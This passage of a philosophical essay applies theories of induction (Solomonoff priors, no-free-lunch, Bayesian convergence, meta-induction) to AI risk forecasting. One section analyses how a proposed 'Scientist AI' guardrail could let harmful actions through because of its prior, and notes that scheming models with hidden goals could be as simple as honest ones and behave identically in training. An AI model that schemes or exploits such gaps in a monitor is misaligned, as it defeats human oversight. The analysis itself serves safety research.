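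The assumption is at least very broad. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that every scientific model consists of precise rules that a computer could follow, given random numbers where the model calls for them. Sterkenburg replies that it's hard to evaluate the claim that everything in nature is computable. The evidence for it is the past success of computable models, and anyone who projects that success into the future is already using induction.

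Simplicity may be a good guide to a universal computer's outputs but a poorer one elsewhere. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studies less powerful machines, for which many simple outputs are improbable. It reports a prediction accuracy of only 63% in one such case, and concludes that this somewhat weakens the argument for preferring simple hypotheses in the physical world. An essay published by Glass Bead objects more generally that simplicity is a practical tool whose value depends on the scientist's theory, and that a formal definition removes this context. Norton could make the same objection to any general rule of induction.

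### Which machine?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Suppose we change one command of the toy machine, so that 11 now means "repeat the next two bits three times, then print 1s forever". The program 1101 still produces 010101 and still has a weight of 1/16, but the machine now predicts a 1 next, with the same 94% confidence it previously gave to a 0. Neither toy machine is universal, but universal computers can differ in the same way. For any string, however complicated, some universal computer can produce it from a one-bit program.

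Any universal computer can run another's programs with the help of an interpreter, so the shortest description of something on one is longer than on the other by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the interpreter. This is the invariance theorem. It limits how much the choice of machine matters, but the limit can be very loose. If a hypothesis is 100 bits longer on one machine than on another, which is about a dozen characters of ordinary text, its prior weight is lower by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. To overcome a disadvantage of that size, the hypothesis would have to make 100 independent observations each twice as probable as its rival does.

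Hutter argues that such extreme disagreements come from contrived machines. He and Rathmanner want a "natural" machine, one without built-in biases towards particular complicated strings. They propose to call a machine natural if it needs only a short interpreter on some reference machine that everyone accepts. But nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and they concede that choosing the most natural one is "obviously a circular endeavor". They expect the choice to matter little in practice because they assume all intuitively natural machines have short interpreters for one another.

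They also recommend giving the method everything we already know, perhaps all of science, before it makes any predictions. With that much data, the choice of machine would hardly affect the predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise notes that the method succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of machine.

This is persuasive when the data can distinguish between the hypotheses. But some hypotheses about AI agree about everything observed so far and differ only about systems that nobody has built. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so more of the same data won't change the odds set by the choice of machine. A pessimist and an optimist could both use Solomonoff's method, with all of science as their data, and disagree because they chose different machines. Neither could choose a machine just to get her preferred answer without the choice looking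 contrived, but differences of 10 or 20 bits between reasonable programming languages are enough to change odds by factors of a thousand or a million.

### No computer can run it

The other well-known problem is that the universal prior is uncomputable. We can run more and more programs and add up the weights of those that produce the data, but some programs run forever, and in general we can't tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything.

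A better algorithm cannot fix this, because the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable method, we can write a program that repeatedly runs the method on the bits printed so far and prints a next bit to which the method gives a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, since our program prints it, but the method never learns to predict it.

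Sterkenburg considers whether Solomonoff's approach could still be a vindication, a defence that shows a method is the best available without showing that it will succeed. The universal predictor's total error never exceeds that of any given computable predictor by more than a fixed amount, so if some computable predictor does well, the universal predictor will too, even in a world that is not computable. Rathmanner and Hutter make a similar claim. But a method is only available if somebody can use it, and Putnam's argument implies that no computable predictor has the universal predictor's guarantee.

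Rathmanner and Hutter see the universal prior as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. They compare it with chess, where a computer could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer can do so in practice, but programs that search much less have beaten the world champion. But the rules of chess define perfect play, and we can test approximations by playing. There are infinitely many universal priors, and a programmer has to decide which one to approximate. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable method, we can choose a machine and limits on computation that make it count as an approximation. The advice to approximate the universal prior therefore doesn't exclude any computable method until someone defends a particular machine.

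Approximations also lose the guarantee of convergence that made the original attractive. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that different computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions. Defenders can therefore keep the exact method, which cannot guide anyone's inferences, or use approximations without that guarantee.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s, seem to imply that no learning method is better than any other. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who eats oatmeal for three days and predicts each morning whether it will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three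 histories, two in another three, and three in the last. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method therefore has an expected error rate of one half.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation is a standard technique that selects the model that does best on data held back from training. On his interpretation, it is no more justified than anti-cross-validation, which selects the model that does worst. Some philosophers have read the theorems as a radical version of Hume's scepticism.

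Critics reply that the conclusion depends on the uniform prior over histories, the same prior as in the urn example. Rathmanner and Hutter call it absurd to consider every colour equally likely for the next raven after seeing only black ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has motivated the uniform prior, and that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

The critics are right about the uniform prior. Hume never claimed that all futures are equally probable, and assuming so means taking a position on what the future holds. But rejecting one prior doesn't justify another. Rathmanner and Hutter support theirs by saying that the world is full of structure and that exploiting it works well in practice. This is an inference from past experience, so as an answer to Hume it is rule-circular. They describe the same circularity in another computer scientist's assumption that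 hypotheses which fit a large set of examples will also fit new ones.

Part of the no-free-lunch result also holds without any prior. In the oatmeal example, every method is wrong every day in one of the histories, and we can see this without assigning probabilities to them. This is close to Hume's point that we can imagine, without contradiction, a future in which our inferences fail. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a version of this claim, that no method using only data can succeed universally, so every such method needs an inductive bias.

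They think we can still justify many algorithms relative to a model, which is a set of hypotheses that the user chooses. Such an algorithm takes the model and the data as inputs. We can then prove that, relative to the model, choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the data is a better policy than choosing the one with the most. We can defend cross-validation over anti-cross-validation in the same way. This justifies the algorithm but not the user's choice of model, for which she needs evidence about the subject.

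Neural networks have inductive biases too, including the bias towards simpler functions that Carlsmith cites. In a 2025 study that Sterkenburg discusses, Mingard and colleagues found that the probability that a network with random parameters computes a given function roughly halved with each extra bit of the function's complexity, which they measured with a standard file-compression algorithm. They noted a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to say that these networks have one particular bias and ask what kinds of data it suits.

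### The prior inside a "Scientist AI"

Some researchers want to build an AI system whose safety would depend partly on its prior. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world, could escape human control. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without having goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

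One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's planned action would cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. A Bayesian system would average over all the theories that fit the data, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of relying on the most probable one. This is an important advantage, because a system that relies on a single theory could give a high probability that an action is safe even when a theory nearly as probable predicts disaster.

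But the average depends on the prior. Suppose two theories fit all the data equally well, and an agent proposes an action that is harmless according to one and lethal according to the other. If the prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of length, and the two theories are equally long, the guardrail calculates a 50% probability of harm. If the theory that predicts death is 10 bits longer, the probability falls to 1/1025, or about 0.1%, and an operator who blocks everything above 1% would allow the action. Ten bits is barely more than one character of text, and translating the theories into another programming language could easily change their relative lengths by that much.

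Bengio and colleagues argue that a Scientist AI would become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because it would get closer to the single optimal solution of its training objective. For a Bayesian system, that solution is the posterior determined by the prior and the data. If the prior gives too little weight to theories in which an action is dangerous, more computing power will bring the system closer to a posterior that underestimates the danger. More data could correct this error, but only if the theories make different predictions about something that people can observe safely.

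The safety case also includes the claim that the prior will favour honest theories over theories with hidden agendas. One argument for this is that "answer honestly, except when lying would help you gain power" is longer than "answer honestly", so a prior that penalises length will favour the honest theory. But this argument only covers dishonest theories that consist of an honest theory plus an exception. A theory built around some simple goal, with honesty as a temporary strategy, might be no longer than the honest theory, as Carlsmith noted about schemers.

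The system would also have to behave as the prior prescribes. Bengio and colleagues expect to use neural networks as approximate inference machines, but a network's design and training give it biases, whatever prior its designers wrote down. Researchers can check for some of these biases by testing the network's probabilities on questions with known answers. For actions unlike any in the tests, an operator could calculate the risk under several reasonable priors and block the action if the risk exceeds the limit under any of them. She would then depend less on a single prior, but she would also block more harmless actions and still have to decide which priors are reasonable.

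## Forecasters who debated AI risk for months and did not agree

A designer who has to decide which priors are reasonable might start with those of informed people, but these differ enormously on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, has twice brought AI experts and skilled forecasters together to see whether discussion would narrow the difference. It had little effect both times. Subjective Bayesians let people start from almost any prior, so in their view neither side has necessarily made a mistake.

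### The tournament and the follow-up

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier contests had been exceptionally accurate. They worked together on their forecasts, and FRI rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about AI in the near term, but neither persuaded the other much about extinction.

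Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who shared their views. FRI therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023 with 22 participants it chose because they disagreed. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the probability of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and FRI expected their estimates to exceed 10%.

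The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which FRI defined as extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because permanent subjection to AI would not count if enough people survived and the economy kept going.

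The sceptical group's median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this slight convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited something like an argument from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

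In 2025, the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article about the project, which Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Because FRI picked people who disagreed, the medians do not show what experts in general think. The project is more useful for finding out why informed people still disagree. Its outcome isn't unusual for an adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

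### What kept them apart

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. At the end of the project, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out one notable exception. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out, but their list left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

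This difference can turn a low estimate into a high one. If catastrophe requires five independent failures, each with a probability of 50%, its probability is about 3%. If survival instead requires five independent successes, each also at 50%, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. Both calculations are correct, but they treat different outcomes as the default, and a forecaster needs some view about AI and society to decide which default is right.

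FRI also tested whether the two groups simply expected different things to happen by 2030. Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

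Expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human lives go very badly. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result because it means some sceptics take the danger seriously but expect it later.

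Timing and severity do not explain all of the disagreement. FRI also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 1% and 32%.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to more basic assumptions. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, the precedent behind Freitas-Groff's highest estimate. The concerned group's standards of evidence also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

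The sceptics and the concerned participants also disagreed about whose change of mind would be informative. If the median superforecaster came to put extinction at 5% or more by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers (who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend) halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change.

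### A larger panel and 241 language models

Forecasters can agree about when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about its risk. Both groups in the 2023 project thought it would probably arrive by 2100, but their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred. That project had only 22 participants, and a larger group might agree more closely. FRI has since created a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the spring of 2026 the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. FRI's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The two medians are close, but they only show agreement about timing.

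*Introducing LEAP* records that, after criticism, FRI reworded one result from its expert panel to match the question it had asked. The average expert thought that 23% of the panellists would say in 2030 that events most closely resembled a scenario of rapid progress. This is different from giving that scenario a 23% probability. Someone could be sure that about a quarter of the panel will choose it, and therefore also sure that most of the panel will not.

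AI models agree with one another about existential risk from AI much more than AI researchers do. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers in November 2026 a survey question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in the original survey, the median was 5% and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

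If the 241 answers were independent, even weak evidence from each would add up to strong evidence. Two answers are independent here if, once we know whether the risk is high or low, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. We can then multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose each model's answer were 1.1 times as probable if the risk is high as if it is low. All 241 together would have a likelihood ratio of 1.1^241, or more than nine billion. If the models were all repeating one source, the combined ratio would still be 1.1.

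The models' answers are much closer to the second case. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which include published estimates of this risk, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive in his statistical model. This might mean that better models assess the danger better, but price is an imperfect measure of capability, and the more expensive models may also differ in their training. Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates persist when developers keep published estimates out of the training data. Until somebody does that, the study is weak evidence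 about the risk, although it is good evidence about the answers AI systems give their users.

### Dutch books

Subjective Bayesians require a person to have coherent probabilities and to update them by conditionalisation, but they place almost no other limits on her prior. *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, by the philosopher Chloé de Canson (2020), describes a radical version in which no coherent probability for an unobserved event is more justified than any other. De Canson remarks that few positions are as unpopular, and that even the philosophers reputed to hold it have avoided the full view.

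The best-known argument for coherence goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if METR reports the dangerous capabilities by 2030, and another pays $100 if it does not. A forecaster who gives the report a probability of 25% should consider $25 a fair price for the first ticket, whether she is buying or selling. If she gives the absence of a report a probability of only 70%, she should consider $70 fair for the second. A bookmaker can then buy both tickets from her for $95. Exactly one will pay out, so she will owe him $100 and lose $5 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

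Somebody can construct a Dutch book against her if and only if her probabilities violate the axioms. She could avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but she would still be inconsistent, because she would still value a guaranteed $100 at $95.

A similar argument supports conditionalisation. Suppose the same forecaster gives a major AI accident by 2040 a 40% probability conditional on METR making the report, but plans to adopt a probability of only 30% if METR makes it. The bookmaker sells her a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if there is an accident, and agrees to refund her if METR makes no report. If METR does make the report, he buys the ticket back for $30, a price she then considers fair, so she loses $10. He also offers her a side bet that wins her $7.50 if there is a report and loses her $2.50 if there isn't, which she considers fair because she gives the report a 25% probability. With both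 bets, she loses $2.50 whether or not METR makes the report.

These arguments require her probabilities to be consistent with one another but hardly restrict what they are. A bookmaker can't guarantee a profit against someone who prices the two tickets at $25 and $75, or against someone who prices them at $1 and $99. A concerned participant at 25% and a sceptic at 0.1% can therefore both be coherent.

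### The same evidence leaves the same gap

Suppose the median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the tournament were two people who agreed on the likelihood ratio of every new piece of evidence. Their prior odds of extinction are 3 to 97 and 0.38 to 99.62, so the expert's odds are about eight times as high. Each piece of evidence multiplies both odds by the same ratio, so the expert's odds stay about eight times as high however much evidence they share.

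| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Superforecaster | AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no new evidence) | 0.38% | 3% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 24% |
| 262 | 50% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 97.4% | 99.7% |

A likelihood ratio of 262 is roughly equivalent to eight independent findings, each twice as probable if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not. The gap between their percentages grows from under 3 points to 39 before it shrinks again, so someone who watched only the percentages might think the two were disagreeing more, even though they agreed about every finding. With enough evidence in the same direction, both would end up near 0% or 100%, and the eightfold difference in odds would stop mattering for most decisions.

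The participants in the 2023 project started much further apart, with odds that differed by a factor of about 333. They also disagreed about the evidence. FRI asked them how they would update if various things happened by 2030. We can find the likelihood ratios their answers imply by dividing the new odds by the old.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' median after it | Concerned median after it | Sceptics' implied ratio | Concerned group's implied ratio |
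|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major powers declare war on each other | 0.20% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous capabilities | 1% | 25% | 10 | 1 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.10% | 2% | 1 | 0.06 |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 1.3% | 17% | 13 | 0.6 |

These ratios are rough because they compare group medians that may come from different people, and because participants spent only about ten minutes on some questions. War between major powers is the only event in the table that both groups interpreted the same way. Such a war would double both groups' odds, which would still differ by a factor of 333. METR's finding would narrow the gap because it would greatly surprise the sceptics, who gave it a 1% chance, while the concerned group would learn little from it.

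The last row is the most surprising because, after two deadly events, the sceptics would become more worried and the concerned group less so. One possible reason is that disasters on that scale would make governments act in time. But when participants answered a ten-minute version of the same question, the concerned group's median went up to 37%, so this result may not be robust.

### When do Bayesians have to agree?

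Bayesians often answer worries about priors by pointing to theorems on which different priors eventually stop mattering. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved one in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be a stream of observations that both of them see. After n observations, the largest disagreement between them about the rest of the stream is

dₙ = sup |P(A | E₁, …, Eₙ) − Q(A | E₁, …, Eₙ)|

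where A ranges over everything that might happen in the rest of the stream, and "sup" picks out the least number that no disagreement exceeds. The theorem's main condition is that neither person rules out what the other allows, so that any set of streams with probability zero for one also has probability zero for the other. If both also update by conditionalisation, each of them gives probability 1 to dₙ shrinking towards zero.

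Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related theorem in 1982, about hypotheses in a formal language rich enough for arithmetic. It assumes that any two possible worlds differ in some observation that will eventually come in. A Bayesian then gives probability 1 to converging on the truth about every hypothesis, and two Bayesians who give probability zero to the same hypotheses also converge with each other. Both theorems also assume countable additivity, which de Finetti rejected. Under this rule, the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities.

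Some of the conditions roughly hold for FRI's participants. They saw much of the same evidence, and nobody ruled out catastrophe, although one sceptic initially put its probability at one in a billion. We can't tell from a few dozen forecasts whether they gave probability zero to the same streams of evidence.

Separation is the condition that clearly fails before 2100. The evidence available by then may be the same whether or not AI is about to cause a catastrophe, as when a scheming model and a sincere one behave identically in training. What people observe will eventually differ between the two cases, but the observation that distinguishes them may be the catastrophe itself. Neither theorem guarantees agreement by any particular date, and people have to decide what to do about AI with only a finite amount of evidence.

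Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is compatible with an even worse failure, in which two people agree about what they will observe but move further apart in what they conclude from it. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both start by giving catastrophe a 50% chance and then watch a series of safety tests. The pessimist expects serious incidents in two-thirds of the tests if catastrophe is coming and in one-third if it is not. The optimist expects the reverse, because she thinks incidents lead to effective regulation. After incidents in ten tests out of ten, the pessimist's probability of catastrophe is 99.9% and the optimist's is 0.1%. Yet they gave the same probability to an incident before each test, and both now give a probability of about two-thirds to an incident in the next one.

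Convergence also has probability 1 only according to each person's own prior. Someone who doubts her prior has no independent reason to trust the guarantee of convergence.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains Robert Aumann's theorem that rational Bayesians with identical priors must have identical posteriors if their posteriors and their rationality are common knowledge among them. They don't have to wait for more evidence. FRI's participants told one another their forecasts and still disagreed. If they were all rational and knew this about one another, their priors must have differed. Otherwise, some may have doubted the others' judgement, which would also explain why each group cared more about its own side changing its mind.

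### Howson's defence of unjustified premises

Colin Howson accepted that Bayesian theory cannot supply a justified prior, but argued in *Hume's Problem* (2000) that the theory still solves the problem of induction. He compared it to deductive logic. The premises "all AI systems are harmless" and "this is an AI system" entail that this system is harmless. The inference is valid even if the first premise is false, and nobody faults logic for failing to establish that premise. Howson treated priors as premises, posteriors as conclusions, and conditionalisation as the rule that leads from one to the other. He wrote that "you must put synthetic judgments in to get synthetic judgments out", meaning judgements whose truth depends on more than logic and the meanings of words.

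The usual objection is that a posterior is only as well justified as the prior it came from. Ramsey raised it, and more recently Samir Okasha and Marc Lange did too. Howson replies that they are asking about conclusions, whereas he set out to explain what makes an inductive inference sound.

De Canson develops this reply in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, drawing on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce thought that inquirers have to begin with the beliefs they already have, rather than by doubting everything, and that only changes to those beliefs need a justification. On this view, a sceptic who starts at 0.1% has to justify how she changes that estimate when she learns something new, but not the estimate she started with.

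Howson's view explains well how two careful people can reason correctly and still disagree, but it doesn't favour induction over its opposite. Someone could have priors on which every harmless AI system makes the next more likely to be lethal, and every nourishing loaf makes the next more likely to be poisonous. If she conditionalises, her inferences are as sound as anyone else's by Howson's standard. Howson could accept this, since logicians also accept valid arguments from absurd premises. But Hume's readers wanted to know why they should expect the next loaf to nourish them, and Howson's answer is that they should if their priors already imply it.

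### Can conditionalisation be justified without the priors?

De Canson's deeper objection is that Howson cannot justify even the rule of inference without also justifying the priors. Under that rule, conditionalisation, people change their old opinions as little as the new evidence permits. She asks why anyone should stay as close as possible to their old opinions if those are mere prejudices.

Her argument depends on a distinction between two versions of the rule. Suppose a forecaster's prior gives catastrophe a 1% probability if METR reports the dangerous capabilities, and METR then reports them. On the narrow-scope version, if the forecaster has that prior, she ought to move to 1%. On the wide-scope version, she ought not to both have that prior and move to any other probability. She could comply by moving to 1%, but the rule leaves open that she should never have had that prior, so it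 does not tell her which posterior to adopt.

Howson needs the narrow version, because he wants a rule for what people should infer from the beliefs they happen to have. De Canson points out that the Dutch book argument for conditionalisation supports only the wide version. In the example above, the forecaster lost money because her conditional probability was 40% and her planned probability was 30%. Her loss shows that the two numbers are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong.

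The most prominent argument for the narrow version comes from Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, who proved in 2006 that conditionalising maximises the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs. But she calculates that expected accuracy from her own prior, so if the prior deserves no trust, neither does the conclusion that conditionalising is best. De Canson concludes that Bayesians must either justify their priors after all or stop treating conditionalisation as the logic of induction.

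One could defend Howson by adopting the wide version instead. This arguably fits his analogy better, because someone who finds the conclusion of a valid deductive argument incredible can give up a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. But conditionalisation then becomes a test of consistency and no longer determines how anyone should respond to evidence. After METR's report, a sceptic could satisfy Howson's rule either by moving to 1% or by deciding that her old opinion about such reports had been a mistake and moving to 20%.

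Another defence is that people can rely on their opinions without being able to justify them, since they have nothing else to reason from. This is plausible for beliefs nobody seriously doubts, such as that bread nourishes, but much less so for the priors in the AI debate. Peirce exempted existing beliefs from justification only when there was no "real and living doubt" about them, and FRI's participants had good reasons for doubt. They knew that other careful people had odds hundreds of times higher or lower than their own, and one of them called her estimate a "very rough back-of-the-envelope" figure. De Canson's objection therefore seems right where it matters most for AI, because a forecaster who has come to doubt her prior can't justify relying on it by updating it correctly.

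Ramsey did not think conditionalisation could provide a logic of discovery. He proposed judging habits of reasoning by whether the beliefs they produce are mostly true, and he recommended matching degrees of belief to observed frequencies. The corresponding test for forecasters is how often their earlier predictions came true.

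## Trusting forecasters by their track record

If one forecaster has been right about AI more often than another, most people would trust her more on the next question. They are reasoning from forecasts they have checked to one they have not, so Hume's argument applies. It would be rule-circular to reply that people with good records have usually gone on to do well. The philosophers Hans Reichenbach and Gerhard Schurz instead tried to prove that relying on the record does at least as well as the alternatives, even if no method does well.

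### Reichenbach's vindication

Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument and in 1938 offered a vindication instead. He compared the inquirer to a physician who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hans Reichenbach thought induction aims to find the limit of a frequency, the value it settles towards as observations continue. His "straight rule" estimates that limit as the frequency observed so far. If a forecaster has been right 80 times in 100, the estimate is 80%. If her success rate has no limit, no method can find one. If it has a limit, then by definition her observed rate must eventually come as close to it as we like and stay there. So if any method can find the limit, the straight rule can too.

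The proof is correct, but it doesn't show how long we have to wait. Suppose the forecaster is wrong about everything after her first 100 forecasts. Her success rate then tends to zero, but after 700 failures in a row the straight rule's estimate is still 10%.

The proof also applies equally to infinitely many rules other than the straight rule. Someone could answer "1%" for the first million observations and use the straight rule from then on, and she would find the limit whenever Reichenbach does. For any finite record, one of these rules gives whatever estimate we like. Reichenbach preferred the straight rule partly because it is easier to use, but that doesn't make it more accurate.

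He also compared the inquirer to a fisherman in unexplored waters, who may as well cast his net. Marc Lange objected that the comparison assumes casting the net carries no risk. A government that relies on an optimistic forecaster could lose a great deal if she is wrong.

Reichenbach knew that a soothsayer might predict events better than induction does, but he argued that we would still need induction to check her record. Schurz's proposal starts from this argument and applies induction to the predictors as well as to the events they predict.

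### Weighting predictors by past success

Schurz describes his method, meta-induction, in *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021). The simplest version copies whichever predictor has the best record, but this can fail badly. Suppose one forecaster always predicts rain, another always predicts a dry day, and the weather alternates, starting dry. Someone who copies the leader, and copies the rain forecaster when the two are tied, will be wrong every day, although each forecaster is right half the time.

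Schurz therefore takes a weighted average. In each round, every predictor gives a probability for some event. Once the outcome is known, each predictor's loss is the distance between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A predictor with a total loss of L so far gets the weight

e^(−ηL)

where η is a positive number that controls how quickly weight moves towards the better predictors. (Schurz defines the weights by each predictor's lead over the weighted average, which gives the same proportions.) With η at 0.43, a predictor that has lost 5 more than another has about an eighth of its weight.

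If there are m predictors and we choose η to suit a known number of rounds, n, then the weighted average's loss per round exceeds the best predictor's by at most

√(ln m / 2n)

Computer scientists call this excess the regret. For ten predictors, the bound is about 0.11 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. Schurz uses a version that doesn't require knowing the number of rounds in advance. Its bound is 1.78 × √(ln m / n), which is about 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. (His example gives 0.0023 after 1,000 rounds, but it leaves out the square root and the factor of 1.78. The correct bound is 0.085.) These bounds are for the worst case, and he reports that the average regret in realistic tests is about 5% of that.

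### Why the proof doesn't assume uniformity

Each predictor starts with a weight of 1, so ten predictors have a total weight of 10. When the weighted average does badly, predictors with much of the weight must have done badly too, so the total shrinks. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best predictor. The weighted average therefore can't keep doing badly unless the best predictor does as well. Working out the details gives

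total regret ≤ (ln m)/η + ηn/8

With ten predictors and 100 rounds, the best choice of η is about 0.43. Each term is then about 5.4, for a total of 10.7, or 0.11 per round.

The regret bound is a fact about weighted averages, and it holds for every possible sequence of events, whether the events are random or chosen by an adversary who knows all the weights. In a world without any regularities, the best predictor and the weighted average would both do badly, but the regret would stay within the bound. The theorem doesn't conflict with Hume's point about demonstration, because it only compares one way of predicting with others.

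The guarantee is even stronger under the logarithmic score, which gives a predictor a loss of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose we give ten predictors equal prior probabilities and conditionalise as if one of them were the true description of the world. The resulting weighted average of their predictions always gives the observed sequence of events at least a tenth of the probability that the best predictor gave it. Its total loss therefore exceeds the best predictor's by at most ln 10, or about 2.3, however many rounds there are. Sterkenburg gives a general bound of this kind that holds for every sequence of outcomes, so conditionalisation has this guarantee even if none of the predictors is a true description of the world.

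### Objections to meta-induction

The guarantee covers only predictors whose forecasts and records we can see. Schurz needs this restriction because of Putnam's argument that every method fails on some sequence that another method predicts perfectly. Schurz considers the restriction harmless, since we could not follow a predictor we can't access. This seems right, but if every available predictor is poor, the weighted average may be poor too. Schurz accepts this and recommends looking for better predictors.

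Eckhart Arnold and others have asked whether a result about a fixed, finite set of predictors can solve Hume's problem. Schurz replied to Arnold and Sterkenburg in a 2021 paper on unboundedly many methods. The bound grows slowly with the number of predictors, and even with a million of them it is only 0.26 after 100 rounds and 0.026 after 10,000. But no guarantee of this kind can be useful if the pool has a predictor for every possible sequence of outcomes. For 100 yes-or-no events there are 2^100 such sequences, which makes the bound 0.59, while answering 50% every time loses only 0.5 per round.

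Schurz argues in two steps that meta-induction supports ordinary induction, the kind we use about bread or AI systems. First, he uses the theorem to justify meta-induction without any inductive assumption. Second, he observes that inductive methods have so far predicted much better than non-inductive ones such as clairvoyance, so meta-induction favours them. He claims this is not circular, because the theorem has already justified relying on past success.

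Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, questions the second step. The theorem supports a policy of following the weighted average, which would mean abandoning ordinary induction if it began to fail. At most, the theorem supports using ordinary induction for the next prediction, and only if induction's record is so good that it has nearly all the weight in the average. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, replies with a meta-inductive method meant to justify generalisations as well as predictions about the near future.

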